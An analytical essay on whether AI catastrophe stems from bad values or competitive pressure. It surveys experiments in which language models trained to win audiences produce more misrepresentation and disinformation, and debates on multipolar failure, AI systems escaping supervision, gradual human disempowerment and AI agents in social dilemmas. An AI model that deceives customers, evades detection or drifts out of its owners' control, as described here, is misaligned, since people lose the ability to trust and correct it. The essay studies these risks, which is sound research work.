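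Above all, people choose which systems to develop, as breeders choose which animals to mate. Breeders can select for docility even when they compete fiercely with each other. Hendrycks thinks the distinction between natural and human selection isn't useful here, because competition largely determines what people choose. Competition does limit developers' choices, but which systems it favors still depends on what customers want and what they can observe.

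Customers mostly want AI systems that are useful and follow instructions. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) concludes that selection makes AI the opposite of selfish, but also inclined to flatter its users and confirm their unrealistic beliefs. So competition could make an AI system's values worse without making it seek power.

Boudry and Friederich agree with the other side that superintelligent systems could be very dangerous if they "go feral", meaning that they reproduce and compete without human supervision. Quillette's later essay *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) also grants that natural selection can produce selfish creatures in software as well as in nature. Boudry writes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that what matters is what the selection favours and who controls reproduction. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) predicts that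 people will keep that control at first by deciding which systems get computing power.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models how people's control over AI systems could favour helpful ones, and how people could lose that control. Helping people takes resources that an AI system could have used to copy itself. But systems that share software and infrastructure can all fail at once, and people may repair the helpful ones first.

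For example, suppose unhelpful systems double in number in a normal year and helpful ones multiply by 1.8. In two years out of ten, a failure destroys 90 per cent of the unhelpful systems but, because of repairs, only half of the helpful ones. Over the decade, the unhelpful systems grow 2.6-fold and the helpful ones 28-fold. If the unhelpful systems learn to repair themselves and also lose only half, they grow 64-fold and eventually outnumber the helpful ones.

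People can also fail to favour helpful systems, because finding out which systems are helpful takes effort, while everyone shares the benefit. Lo and Zhao therefore treat this effort as a public good, which people are tempted to leave to others. If they do, a collective action problem among people makes the values of AI systems worse. Punishing bad systems more heavily doesn't necessarily help, because if inspections are unreliable, strong penalties can favour systems that are good at evading detection.

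### Training models to win

According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), training is the most obvious selection pressure on today's most powerful AI systems. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens when developers train models to win over an audience. They had two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for Amazon products, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news articles. They told the models to stay faithful to the information provided.

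For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote competing messages, and twenty simulated people each chose the one they preferred. Another model, GPT-4o mini, played all twenty from short biographies, one of which described Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. El and Zou then trained the writing model on the message that most of the audience preferred. In a second version, the model also learned to predict what each audience member thought of the messages.

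They tested the trained models against the untrained ones on new material, so a win rate of 50 per cent would mean no improvement. A more capable model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for several kinds of problem. The table gives the results for the second version of the training:

| Setting | Problem | Qwen: win rate | Qwen: messages with the problem | Llama: win rate | Llama: messages with the problem |
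|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Misrepresentation | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections | Disinformation | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Elections | Populist language | 53.0% | 26.7% → 29.9% | 54.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Social media | Disinformation | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Social media | Encouraging unsafe acts | 57.5% | 1.6% → 1.9% | 52.4% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

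Problems became more common in nine of the ten cases, and also in nine with the simpler training. One trained model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. Another changed the death toll of a bombing from "at least 78" to 80.

The paper's abstract makes the effect sound larger. The 188.6 per cent rise in disinformation it reports for social media amounts to about three more posts containing disinformation in every hundred. It also pairs a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but these results come from different training methods. The method that produced the 6.3 per cent gain raised deceptive marketing by 5.7 per cent. For elections, the abstract pairs the gain in votes from one model, Llama, with the rise in disinformation from another, Qwen.

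The measures of harm are crude too. The disinformation check flagged only figures that weren't in the source, so it would count a harmless number as disinformation and miss any lie that didn't include a new figure. The populism check flagged phrases such as "fight for the people", which needn't be dishonest. When El and Zou compared the checks with human judgements on a hundred examples, most did well, but the unsafe-encouragement check missed four cases in ten.

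They also repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income, and whether they lived in a city. The trained models again won more often. On average, misrepresentation rose by 18 per cent and populist language by 19 per cent, but election disinformation didn't change and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly. The results for sales and populism therefore look more reliable than the rest.

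Real people also preferred the trained model's writing, choosing the trained version of Llama's sales pitches 520 times out of 925, or 56 per cent. This shows that training a model on a simulated audience can make it more persuasive to real people, but it doesn't show that dishonesty persuaded them. El and Zou suggest that training on real people's reactions might reduce the problem, because actual customers can return a product that isn't what the seller promised.

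El and Zou also had no comparison model that received extra training without being trained to win. Any extra training can make a model less careful, so a model trained on randomly chosen messages would have shown how much of the change came from competing for the audience.

Even so, the sales results resemble Alexander's argument on a small scale. A seller using the trained Llama wins 56 per cent of the time against a seller using the untrained one. Once both use the trained model, each wins half the time again, but more of their pitches are misleading, which mostly harms the customers.

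The sellers could still remove misleading pitches before training on the winning ones, though they might lose some sales. The company that provides the model can also restrict what they do. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o mini, OpenAI's system rejected the election task but allowed the other two.

### When dread creates the trap

Values can also create a trap where none existed. Suppose two states can each race to build a powerful AI or hold back. If one races, there is a 10 per cent chance of a disaster, and otherwise it wins. If both race, the chance is 20 per cent, and otherwise each is equally likely to win. Winning is worth 1, the disaster is worth −20 to both, and a rival's victory is worth −*d*, where *d* measures how much a state dreads it. One state's average payoffs are:

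| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 0 | −2 − 0.9*d* |
| **Race** | −1.1 | −3.6 − 0.4*d* |

If *d* is 1, each state does better by holding back whatever the other does, so there is no trap. Once *d* is above 3.2, a state would rather race if its rival does, and the states are in a stag hunt. At a *d* of 10, each state must be 76 per cent sure that the other will hold back before it does so itself. If each thinks the other's victory would be as bad as the disaster itself, it must be 88 per cent sure. The technology and the prize are the same in all these cases. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, enmity similarly makes teams cut corners on safety.

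One side's dread of defeat isn't enough to start this race. If North dreads defeat but knows that South doesn't, North can safely hold back, because South has no reason to race. If North is unsure whether South dreads defeat, it may race anyway.

War can make people dread defeat intensely. Hendrycks imagines commanders who are certain to lose a war if their enemy gives AI weapons more freedom and they don't, but who see a 10 per cent chance of losing control of their own weapons if they do. They will take that risk if they think defeat would be more than a tenth as bad as losing control. They will easily think so if they expect the enemy to destroy their nation, but probably not if they expect to lose only a border province.

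A high *d* doesn't always mean bad values. One government may dread a rival's victory because it hates the rival's religion, and another because the rival has promised to enslave its people. In the second case the dread is reasonable, and the rival's values create the trap for both sides.

Competition can spread such values. Hendrycks describes Nazism as an idea that spread very effectively, through propaganda and then war, even though it led to the deaths of millions of Germans. An ideology that makes compromise with outsiders unthinkable may help a movement defeat its domestic rivals, and then leave neighbouring countries with little choice but to arm.

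### When both causes are necessary

Values and competition affect each other, but we can still tell them apart by asking what would happen this year if the clothing manufacturer had different values or different rivals. The feedback between them affects how long a remedy lasts. Kinder owners may not stay in business if the competition continues, and ending the competition may come too late if it has already filled the industry with owners who don't care. The replacement test therefore needs a time frame, since its answer may be different for the next year than for the next twenty.

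Working out how much of a harm each cause is responsible for is harder. In Gan's model of three AI labs, the 75 per cent chance of catastrophe would fall by 63 percentage points if speed no longer helped a lab win the market (a change in the situation), and by 42 if each lab took into account the danger to all three (which could come from a change in values). The two reductions add up to 105 points, more than the whole risk, so they can't be read as each cause's share of it.

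The overlap arises because either change would prevent some of the same catastrophes. Better values would remove 42 points of risk if they came first, but at most the remaining 12 if the situation changed first. Neither order is the correct one, so no fixed share of the risk can be attributed to values.

The opposite problem arises when either cause would be enough to produce the harm. Suppose the landowner poisons the lake in the same week that the households' waste would have killed the fish. Neither a kinder landowner nor a sewer alone would have saved them. Someone who tested each change separately would conclude that neither the landowner nor the waste mattered, although saving the fish required dealing with both.

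It is more useful to ask which cause is cheaper to change and how long the change would last. Suppose dishonest managers and fierce competition together lead an industry to sell dangerous products, and removing either cause would prevent this. Recruiting honest managers would cost $10 million, but competition would drive them out after two years. An inspection scheme that stopped firms from gaining by dishonesty would cost $30 million and last ten years. Inspection would be better value, at $3 million per year of safety compared with $5 million for recruiting honest managers. Choosing inspection would not make the dishonest managers any less to blame for the products they had already sold.

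## Could AI systems that obey their owners still cause catastrophe?

An AI system is intent-aligned if it tries to do what its owner or operator wants. This protects owners from their own systems, but not other people from the owners. An intent-aligned system would have helped the landowner choose a poison for the lake. A chatbot can also serve a seller by misleading customers, as in the "Moloch's Bargain" experiments. Those harms come from an owner's values or from an externality. It is less obvious that obedient systems could cause a catastrophe that none of their owners wanted.

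### Companies that run themselves

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch argues that AI systems that obey their owners could still cause catastrophe. "Multipolar" describes a world in which many AI systems and their owners share power. His main story begins with software that advises managers. It soon becomes good enough to replace most of them, and companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies start trading mainly with one another, because they can make deals faster than companies run by people. One of these companies develops a version that does engineering, including improving the management software. Within a few years, software and robots have replaced nearly all the workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

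Few people object at first, because goods become very cheap. Regulators can't follow what the companies are doing, and even the boards can't tell whether their companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity". By the time people realise that the companies' aims are incompatible with human survival, the factories are too well defended and too necessary to shut down. The companies eventually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

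Critch tells the story several times with different details but the same ending. In one version, software replaces the engineers before the managers. In another, banks automate to keep up with the companies, and governments demand detailed reports on what the companies are doing. But the companies move to countries with looser rules, and the stricter countries must relax theirs or fall behind.

He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, which tends towards the same result whichever agents carry out the steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it doesn't matter much who walks in front. Persuading the whole group to eat elsewhere may even be easier than persuading one member.

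In the production story, competition keeps the process going because a company that refuses to automate loses its business to another. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped Critch with the idea, thinks that roles such as producer and consumer, and market-wide features such as monopolies and regulation, explain these outcomes better than individual firms' choices do. If that is right, replacing one company's leaders or its AI system would change very little.

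The stories assume competition is this strong but don't show that it is. One reader who greatly admires the post still objects that large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and that customers can rebel.

Critch thinks it would help to give every agent a strong preference against sidelining people, and also to reduce the pressure to compete, and that we arguably need both. In the discussion under the post, he gave at least a 10 per cent chance that two or more cultures would race like this until humanity died out this century, and at most about a 3 per cent chance that a single system would take over the world.

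### Would a loyal system have warned its owner?

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano was puzzled by what happens to the shareholders in Critch's story. They own the companies, and the systems supposedly serve them, yet they end up with nothing. Christiano asked why a loyal AI chief executive wouldn't discuss the problem openly with its board. He thought a system that keeps its owners happy from day to day while drifting further from what they really want is a central example of misalignment. In his view, the catastrophe wouldn't happen if each system were properly aligned with its owner.

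Critch replied that boards would give up those conversations voluntarily. In his scenario, the AI executive at first meets its board regularly. Then rivals that skip such meetings start to move faster, so the board tells its system to stop asking. The system may warn that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, and the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they can't agree on a deal.

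Part of the dispute is about the word "aligned". Christiano would call a system misaligned if it took his property and wouldn't return it when asked, even if preventing this would have required slow daily meetings. Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree and thinks it is dangerous to treat almost full alignment as full alignment. For example, if each of 1,000 successive decisions preserved 99.9 per cent of what the owner wanted, only 37 per cent would be left. Errors build up like this only if nobody corrects them, and the board has cancelled the meetings where it could have corrected them.

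Carl Shulman, another researcher in the discussion, thought that governments would step in. The United States, its allies and China control most of the world economy, and they have regulated companies for reasons much less serious than human extinction. If their AI advisers were loyal enough to tell them the truth, leaders would learn that uncontrolled automation was going to kill them too. Shulman compared their position to avoiding nuclear war, where leaders protect their own lives, rather than to cutting carbon emissions for the good of the world. He accepted that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks even with aligned advisers, but thought they probably wouldn't.

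Rohin Shah thought the story needs both a failure of alignment and a failure of coordination, and that largely fixing either would make it implausible. He guessed that technical researchers could do more good by working on intent alignment, but thought this mattered much less than which subject a researcher found more interesting. Critch strongly agreed with that last point. He objected that almost everyone worried about extinction from AI worked on alignment and almost nobody on cooperation, but said he was not asking anyone to abandon alignment.

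Christiano also agreed that the world would be safer if people could reach mutually beneficial deals more often. He expected coordination between reasonably aligned AI systems to be much like coordination between people, so he thought improving existing human institutions would usually help more than technical research on groups of AI agents. Critch thought the problem was different for AI systems, and that technical inventions could also help people cooperate.

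Their real disagreement is about how much a company or country loses by staying under human control. Christiano thinks it loses almost nothing once its AI systems are aligned, because they can pursue profit as hard as any rival's and still let people decide how to spend it. He estimated that if the average owner reinvested 99 per cent of income and a more humane owner reinvested 95 per cent, the humane owner's share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If growth is proportional to the fraction reinvested, that share would fall by only 31 per cent, but an owner who reinvested 50 per cent would lose 99 per cent of his share.

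Critch expects the handicap to be larger, because people take time to decide and to bargain with one another. He also worries about advantages that are too small to alarm a regulator but add up over the years. Another participant suggested that competition is the main obstacle to holding meetings between the AI executive and its board if those meetings stay easy but slow, and that alignment is the main obstacle if they get harder as the systems become more capable.

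### Two owners, two agents

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) separates the two kinds of failure mathematically. In its model, each owner hands all decisions to their own AI agent. An owner has a control problem if their agent doesn't do what they want, and the owners have a cooperation problem if their agents work together badly.

In one example, two self-driving cars can each take a motorway or a road along the beach. If a car takes the motorway when its passenger wanted the sea view, that is a control problem. But suppose both passengers value the motorway at 6 and the beach road at 2, and congestion lowers those values by 3 if both cars take the motorway or by 2 if both take the beach road. A car that serves only its own passenger will take the motorway whatever the other car does, so both passengers get 3. If the cars took turns on the motorway,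 the passengers would average 4.

The two farms can also have both problems. As before, each farm gets 3 if both treat their waste and 1 if both dump it, while a lone dumper gets 5 and a lone treater 0. Suppose each farm leaves the decision to an AI agent, and a disloyal agent also diverts 2 from its farm for its own purposes. Each farm then receives:

| | Agents can't make a binding deal | Agents can make a binding deal |
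|---|---|---|
| **Both agents loyal** | 1 | 3 |
| **Both agents disloyal** | −1 | 1 |

Without a deal, loyal agents dump the waste, just as the farmers would. Sourbut and colleagues prove that owners can lose almost everything they might have gained even when their agents are perfectly loyal and competent. In the table, a farmer who receives 1 can't tell from that alone whether the agent is stealing or is loyal but has no deal to stop the dumping.

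Less loyal agents might be better for both farms. If both agents cared about the neighbouring farm as much as their own, they could safely treat the waste, and each farm would get 3. But if only North had such an agent, that agent would treat North's waste while South's agent dumped, and North would get 0. North therefore has no reason to choose an impartial agent unless South does too.

Sourbut and colleagues divide each problem further into alignment and capability. An agent's individual alignment is 1 if it ranks all prospects as its owner does and 0 if it ranks them in the opposite order. Its individual capability is the share of the possible gain it secures, given what the other agents do. Collective alignment measures how closely the agents' preferences match the group's.

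Collective capability measures how far the agents get from the worst equilibrium towards the best possible total. The farms average 1 in the worst equilibrium and 3 in the best outcome, so agents that achieved an average of 2.5 would have a collective capability of 0.75. If the agents are perfectly loyal and competent and measure payoffs on the same scale as their owners, the average owner loses at most

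(1 − collective capability) × (best average − worst equilibrium average).

Here that is 0.25 × 2, or 0.5.

High scores on three of the measures don't guarantee a good result. In the traveller's dilemma, two agents each name a number from 2 to 100. Both receive the lower number, but the agent that named it gains an extra 2 and the other loses 2. If both name 100, each gets 100. But an agent can get 101 by naming 99, its rival can then do better by naming 98, and so on down to the only equilibrium, where both name 2. The agents' interests are almost identical, since both want high numbers, yet they end up with 2 each instead of 100. Sourbut and colleagues also show that in some games, tiny mistakes by individual agents can turn the best outcome into nearly the worst.

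Even perfect control and cooperation can produce an unfair result. Suppose the farms' agents maximise the sum of their scores, and North's agent multiplies its scores by ten. The agents will choose for North to dump and South to treat, because 10 × 5 + 0 is more than 10 × 3 + 3. North then gets 5 and South gets nothing, even though each agent ranks the outcomes exactly as its owner does.

Measuring these properties in real systems would be harder. In Sourbut and colleagues' experiments with randomly generated games, alignment was much easier to estimate than capability. To estimate both kinds of capability, researchers need to watch the agents act alone and together. A developer that tests only its own agent will therefore learn little about how well that agent would cooperate with a rival's.

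The model doesn't settle the argument between Critch and Christiano, because the owners take no actions in it. Christiano expects a loyal agent in a prisoner's dilemma to consult its owner, and he expects the owners to look for a deal. The model shows what can happen if the owners don't have time to negotiate or have told their agents not to ask.

### Loyal negotiators that go to war

Owners might also leave the deal-making to their AI systems. Jesse Clifton, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, argued in a 2020 research agenda that systems with different owners could fail to reach a settlement even when all the owners would prefer one to conflict. Each system may have information it can't credibly share, or make threats it can't take back. In 2021 his colleague Stefan Torges suggested that, to prevent this, developers might have to agree in advance on how their systems will bargain,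 since two systems with incompatible ideas of a fair settlement could fight even if both were loyal to their owners.

Suppose two states' AI negotiators are dividing a disputed territory. If neither makes a binding threat, each state gets 5. If only one commits itself to fight unless it gets most of the territory, the other backs down, and they get 7 and 3. If both commit, they go to war and each gets −20. Let *q* be the chance that the other negotiator commits. Committing is worthwhile when

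7(1 − *q*) − 20*q* > 5(1 − *q*) + 3*q*, or *q* < 0.08.

If two loyal AI negotiators each estimate a 5 per cent chance that the other will commit, both will commit, and their states will be at war.

Critch describes a faster version, which he calls a flash war. Two countries build AI systems to watch each other's weapons, and each promises total retaliation for any attack. One system malfunctions and falsely reports an attack, and the war that follows kills everyone. The outcome is the same whether the system retaliates automatically or people follow public instructions to retaliate when it reports an attack. A more reliable detector would reduce the danger, as would an arrangement that didn't rely on each side threatening to annihilate the other.

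Shulman objected that a system capable enough to run a country's defences should also be good at predicting that its strategy might end in disaster. A loyal system would give its leaders an accurate forecast, so war should rarely surprise them. In the territory example, two negotiators that each expect a 5 per cent chance of commitment are badly mistaken, because both are certain to commit.

Accurate forecasts would help a great deal but wouldn't remove the risk. If each negotiator correctly predicts how often the other commits, in equilibrium each commits 8 per cent of the time. Both commit in only 0.64 per cent of disputes, but over 100 separate disputes the chance of at least one war is 47 per cent. The owners would do better to forbid such threats, provided each could check that the other had done so.

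Another participant replied to Shulman that leaders might trust a system with military decisions because it had done well at other work, and might be too rushed to test it properly. A loyal system that sincerely overrates its own judgement would pass that confidence on to its owner. The cause would then be partly error, which developers could reduce by testing how their systems handle conflicts before anyone relies on them.

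### Losing influence gradually

Critch's story is mostly about companies. *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) applies a similar argument to culture and government. Institutions pay attention to people partly because they need them, and AI could end that need without anyone deciding to take power away from the public.

Taxes are one example. Suppose a government raises 100 billion a year, 80 billion of it from workers' wages. A strike by half the workforce would cost the government 40 billion, so it has good reason to listen to workers. If taxes on AI profits later supply 95 billion and wages only 5 billion, the same strike costs 2.5 billion. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI could give states great influence over culture and behaviour, which might make it harder for citizens to organise. They expect citizens' loss of influence to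 be permanent, and they think that making each AI system follow its designers' intentions wouldn't be enough to prevent it.

Kulveit supports the obvious remedy of giving everyone a loyal AI representative, but doubts that it would be enough, because companies and states could afford more capable ones. At present, a company being sued still relies on human brains, so one clever person can sometimes outwit it. If both sides relied on AI, the side with more computing power might usually win. A company could also design its systems to work together, whereas millions of personal representatives would have different aims.

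Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks ordinary self-interest would prevent complete disempowerment if alignment were solved. Shareholders, board members and officials all want to keep their power, so each would refuse an arrangement that took it away, without needing to coordinate.

A defender of the disempowerment argument answered with an example of two competing groups. Group A tells its AI to become as powerful as possible. Group B tells its AI to do the same while keeping people in charge. If only the more powerful group survives, the defender expects A to win but its people to lose control of the group.

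Greenblatt replied that B's AI could seek power in exactly the same way and still let people decide what to do with it in the long run. Keeping everyone alive would require few resources, since feeding the whole world takes only about 1 per cent of current world output. Solving alignment could set B back much more. Suppose that before this work, B is equally likely to be anywhere from three months behind to three months ahead. If B then spends a month on alignment and has an even chance of succeeding, its chance of winning with an aligned system falls from one in two to one in six. Greenblatt considers this a failure of alignment, and a setback that B would face only once.

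The defender expects owners to keep facing such choices. A loyal system might tell its owner that it could build a successor with a 90 per cent chance of being aligned, and that an aligned successor would beat the competition. The owner might well accept. After five upgrades like this, the chance that every successor was aligned would be only 59 per cent. This is a serious problem for Christiano's reply to Critch, because the system warns its owner honestly and obeys, and the owner still goes ahead for fear of losing to a rival.

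Greenblatt's argument also implies protection only for the people who own or control AI systems. He accepts that most people might lose their jobs. A commenter on *the risk of gradual disempowerment from ai* imagines an extreme case in which a billionaire controls the earth and kills almost everyone who doesn't share his ideology, while his AI systems still take orders. The commenter doesn't count this as an existential threat, since humanity would survive and could still achieve a great deal. It would still be a catastrophe for nearly everyone alive, caused by the billionaire's values rather than a coordination failure.

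Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe many ways a loss of influence could reinforce itself, but not how people might resist it. Jedlička expects people to notice what is happening, argue about what it means and organise against it. Their resistance might not be peaceful. Just as fear that a bank will fail can cause a run that ruins it, the mere expectation of very powerful AI could cause serious conflict before the technology arrives.

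*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* asks whether people could deal with these problems as they emerge. An AI takeover or a coup might leave no time to respond, but a slow loss of influence should leave time. The essay also questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad, since people are often selfish and incompetent, and aligned systems might govern better. Jedlička's objection and the argument that people could respond in time are both most convincing while people still have the power to act on what they notice. In the tax example, the threat of a strike is strong at first but weak by the time the change is obvious.

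### Language models in social dilemmas

Researchers have started to test what AI agents do in such traps. In 2024 Giorgio Piatti and colleagues built GovSim, in which five language-model agents shared a fishery, a pasture or a factory town's clean water. In the fishing version, the lake starts with 100 tonnes of fish. Each month the agents choose how much to catch, and can then talk to one another. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tonnes. The agents can take 10 tonnes each month forever, but if they each try to take 12, they empty the lake in the third month.

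Most of the models exhausted the resource within the simulated year. Even the best model sustained it in fewer than 54 per cent of runs. Letting the agents talk to each other helped, and so did prompting them to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did. Piatti and colleagues thought most models failed because they couldn't work out the long-term effects of their choices on the group. Such a failure is closer to an error than to a prisoner's dilemma, so more capable models might avoid it without being any more cooperative.

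Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GT-HarmBench*, tested 15 newer models on a much wider range of situations. They took 1,612 entries from a catalogue of AI risks and had GPT-5.1 pick out the ones where several parties affect each other's choices. GPT-5.1 then wrote scenarios that matched six simple games, and checked that each scenario was realistic and matched its game. This left 1,535 scenarios. In most of the tests, a model played against a copy of itself, and neither could communicate with the other. Cobben and colleagues counted an outcome as good if it gave the two sides the highest possible total payoff:

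| Game | Scenarios | Good outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 490 | 47% |
| Chicken | 379 | 77% |
| Stag hunt | 317 | 57% |
| Coordination (both sides only need to match) | 180 | 80% |
| Battle of the sexes (both want to match, but on different options) | 141 | 47% |
| No conflict | 28 | 100% |

Overall, the models missed the best outcome 39 per cent of the time. Claude 4.5 Opus cooperated in 98 per cent of the prisoner's dilemmas, and Grok 4.1 Fast in 2 per cent. Doing well in one game didn't guarantee doing well in another. Gemini 3 Flash cooperated in 18 per cent of prisoner's dilemmas but 85 per cent of stag hunts. More capable models weren't consistently better for the group.

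A model can fail this test while obeying its user. In one scenario, the user is a defence minister who must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or build them quickly, while a rival state makes the same choice. Building is better for the minister's country whatever the rival does. Grok advised building and Claude advised limits, and the benchmark scores Claude's answer higher. But if the rival builds, Claude's advice gives the minister the worst possible result. Grok may have been the more obedient adviser, unless the minister also cared about the rival's people. Prisoner's dilemmas like this one account for about 44 per cent of the benchmark's failures, so the overall figure reflects whose interests the models served as much as how well they coordinated.

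The stag hunts are better evidence that loyal agents can fail their owners, because both sides would gain from cooperating in them. But the models didn't know they were playing against copies of themselves, so some may have had good reason to play safe. When Cobben and colleagues paired different models, results were 6 percentage points worse on average, and most of the loss fell on the most cooperative models.

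The presentation of the problem also affected the models' choices. When the researchers added numerical payoffs to the stories, the models chose more selfishly, and good outcomes in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken became about 11 percentage points less common. When they removed the story and left only the numbers, models defected in 91 per cent of prisoner's dilemmas. A model that seems cooperative when it reads about drones and frightened citizens may therefore be much less cooperative when given a table of expected profits.

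Cobben and colleagues also tried five kinds of institution on six of the models. A trusted mediator who privately recommended an action to each side raised good outcomes from 62 to 93 per cent. Contracts raised them by only 3 percentage points overall, and made outcomes worse in the game of chicken. Models that were told the other side would give way often pressed ahead, and cases where neither side gave way rose from 6 to 38 per cent. Letting the two sides exchange messages also raised such cases, to 26 per cent.

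The mediator and the contracts were only text added to the prompt, so the mediator's success may partly reflect the models' willingness to follow a recommendation. An owner who told their agent to ignore the mediator might get a different result. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages may not hold for later ones.

Neither experiment gave the agents an owner they could consult, so neither tests Christiano's main claim. Researchers could test it by assigning each agent a human owner, letting the agent interrupt the game to ask for instructions, and deducting part of the owner's winnings for each interruption. They could then count how often agents warned their owners about a trap, and how often owners told them to continue despite the warning.

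## Which remedies suit which cause

If an owner overrides a loyal AI system's warning because he fears losing to a rival, an agreement with that rival could help. It would do nothing if he overrides the warning because he doesn't care who gets hurt. Remedies for AI risk can change what the agents want, what each choice earns them, what they know about each other, what they can bind themselves to do, or how many of them there are.

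| What changes | Examples | What it can remove | What it leaves | What it may worsen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values | Alignment research, screening and replacing leaders | Indifference or malice in people and AI systems | Pressure on well-meaning developers to hurry | The race, if developers feel safer |
| Payoffs | Liability, fines | Prisoner's dilemmas and externalities | People who don't mind the penalty | Concealment of accidents |
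| Information | Outside evaluators, measures of progress | Error, and stag hunts where each side doubts the other | Prisoner's dilemmas and externalities | A close race, if rivals learn how close it is |
| Commitment | Conditional pledges, treaties | Stag hunts, and prisoner's dilemmas if someone enforces the deal | Parties who never wanted a deal | Harm to outsiders, if the deal becomes a cartel |
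| Number of players | Mergers, a single joint project | The race | The values of whoever is left in charge | The damage that bad values can do |

Few actual proposals fit in a single row. A treaty with inspectors and fines, for example, changes information, commitment and payoffs together.

### Better systems and better leaders

Alignment researchers try to give AI systems the values their developers intended. Their work might have kept OpenAI's agents out of Hugging Face, but it doesn't stop an owner from giving a harmful order, or rivals from pressuring each other to move faster.

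Alignment research can even speed up a race. Suppose a developer builds one system a year, each with a 4 per cent risk of disaster. If alignment research halves the risk per system and the developer then feels safe enough to build three a year, the yearly risk rises to almost 6 per cent. Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests the opposite effect, because developers give up less growth by pacing development when safety research is faster. Both effects are plausible, so a government that pays for alignment research has reason to limit the speed of development as well.

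Screening leaders works better before an appointment than after it. Althaus and Baumann propose developing tests for malevolence that are hard to fake. If 10 of 1,000 candidates are malevolent, a test that catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the others would flag 9 malevolent candidates and 99 others. Rejecting all 108 would cut the share of malevolent candidates from 1 per cent to about 0.1 per cent and leave the board 892 people to choose from. But a sitting chief executive who failed the test would have only an 8 per cent chance of being malevolent, which is a poor reason to dismiss anyone. The chance would be higher if malevolent people are especially keen to run AI companies. Even then, a decent successor would face the same rivals and investors.

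### Penalties and the chance of being caught

Two companies have agreed to slow down, and one is thinking of cheating. It gains 2 if nobody notices and loses 6 if inspectors catch it. If *q* is the chance of detection, cheating is worth

2(1 − *q*) − 6*q* = 2 − 8*q*,

which is negative when *q* is above 25 per cent. In general, the chance of detection has to exceed the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the loss.

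Inspectors may need to catch more than one cheat in four if the prize is larger. If cheating could win the whole race and was worth 20, they would need a 77 per cent chance of catching it, or the penalty would have to rise to 60. If regulators let half of the cheats they catch keep their gains, the original 25 per cent becomes 50. Cheating is more likely to be caught on longer projects, since a 10 per cent chance of detection each month adds up to 27 per cent over a three-month project.

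If someone barely minds the penalty, so that it feels like a loss of 0.1 instead of 6, inspectors would need a 95 per cent chance of catching him to deter him. If he doesn't mind it at all, or wants to make the attempt whatever happens to him afterwards, no penalty will deter him. The leaders of Aum Shinrikyo, who kept trying new weapons after repeated failures, may have been close to this.

The only way to stop such people is to deny them the means. Companies that make DNA to order can check for dangerous sequences, AI companies can block questions about biological weapons, and developers can protect a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from thieves. These measures work whatever the attacker wants, but they also hinder honest researchers.

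Liability penalizes harm after it happens. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei's view that AI companies should pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they obey an AI safety law, but that liability alone isn't enough. Mowshowitz agrees, because liability doesn't give companies the right incentives.

One limit of liability is that a company can't lose more than it has. A company worth $1 trillion that runs a 1 per cent risk of doing $10 trillion of damage creates an expected harm of $100 billion, but its own expected loss is at most $10 billion. It would refuse to spend $50 billion on a precaution that removed the risk, although the precaution would be worth twice its price. And if the disaster killed everyone, nobody would be left to sue. A regulator can avoid this problem by fining companies for taking the risk, before anything goes wrong. But heavy fines give companies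 more reason to hide their near misses.

### A few destroyers or many ordinary people

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (mostly good) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be an invention that by default ruins the civilisation that draws it. Bostrom defines ruin as anything at least as bad as killing 15 per cent of the world's people or halving output per person for more than a decade.

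He hypothesises that if technology keeps advancing, the world will almost certainly suffer such a disaster at some point unless it leaves its present condition. In that condition, states can't reliably prevent individuals from committing crimes, the world can't reliably solve its collective action problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

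One kind of black ball gives those few people the means to cause mass destruction. Bostrom imagines that nuclear weapons were easy to make from ordinary materials. Suppose 1,000 people would use such a bomb, and each has a 1 per cent chance of succeeding in a given year. At least one of them would almost certainly succeed that year. If 90 per cent of them changed their minds, the chance of at least one success would still be 63 per cent a year.

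The other kind can occur even if nobody wants to cause destruction. In one of Bostrom's examples, two powers can each destroy the other without suffering retaliation, so each is tempted to strike first. In another, the climate is much more sensitive than it really is, and everyone's ordinary emissions add up to a catastrophe. In the climate example, changing the values of 90 per cent of people would remove most of the damage, if their emissions were typical.

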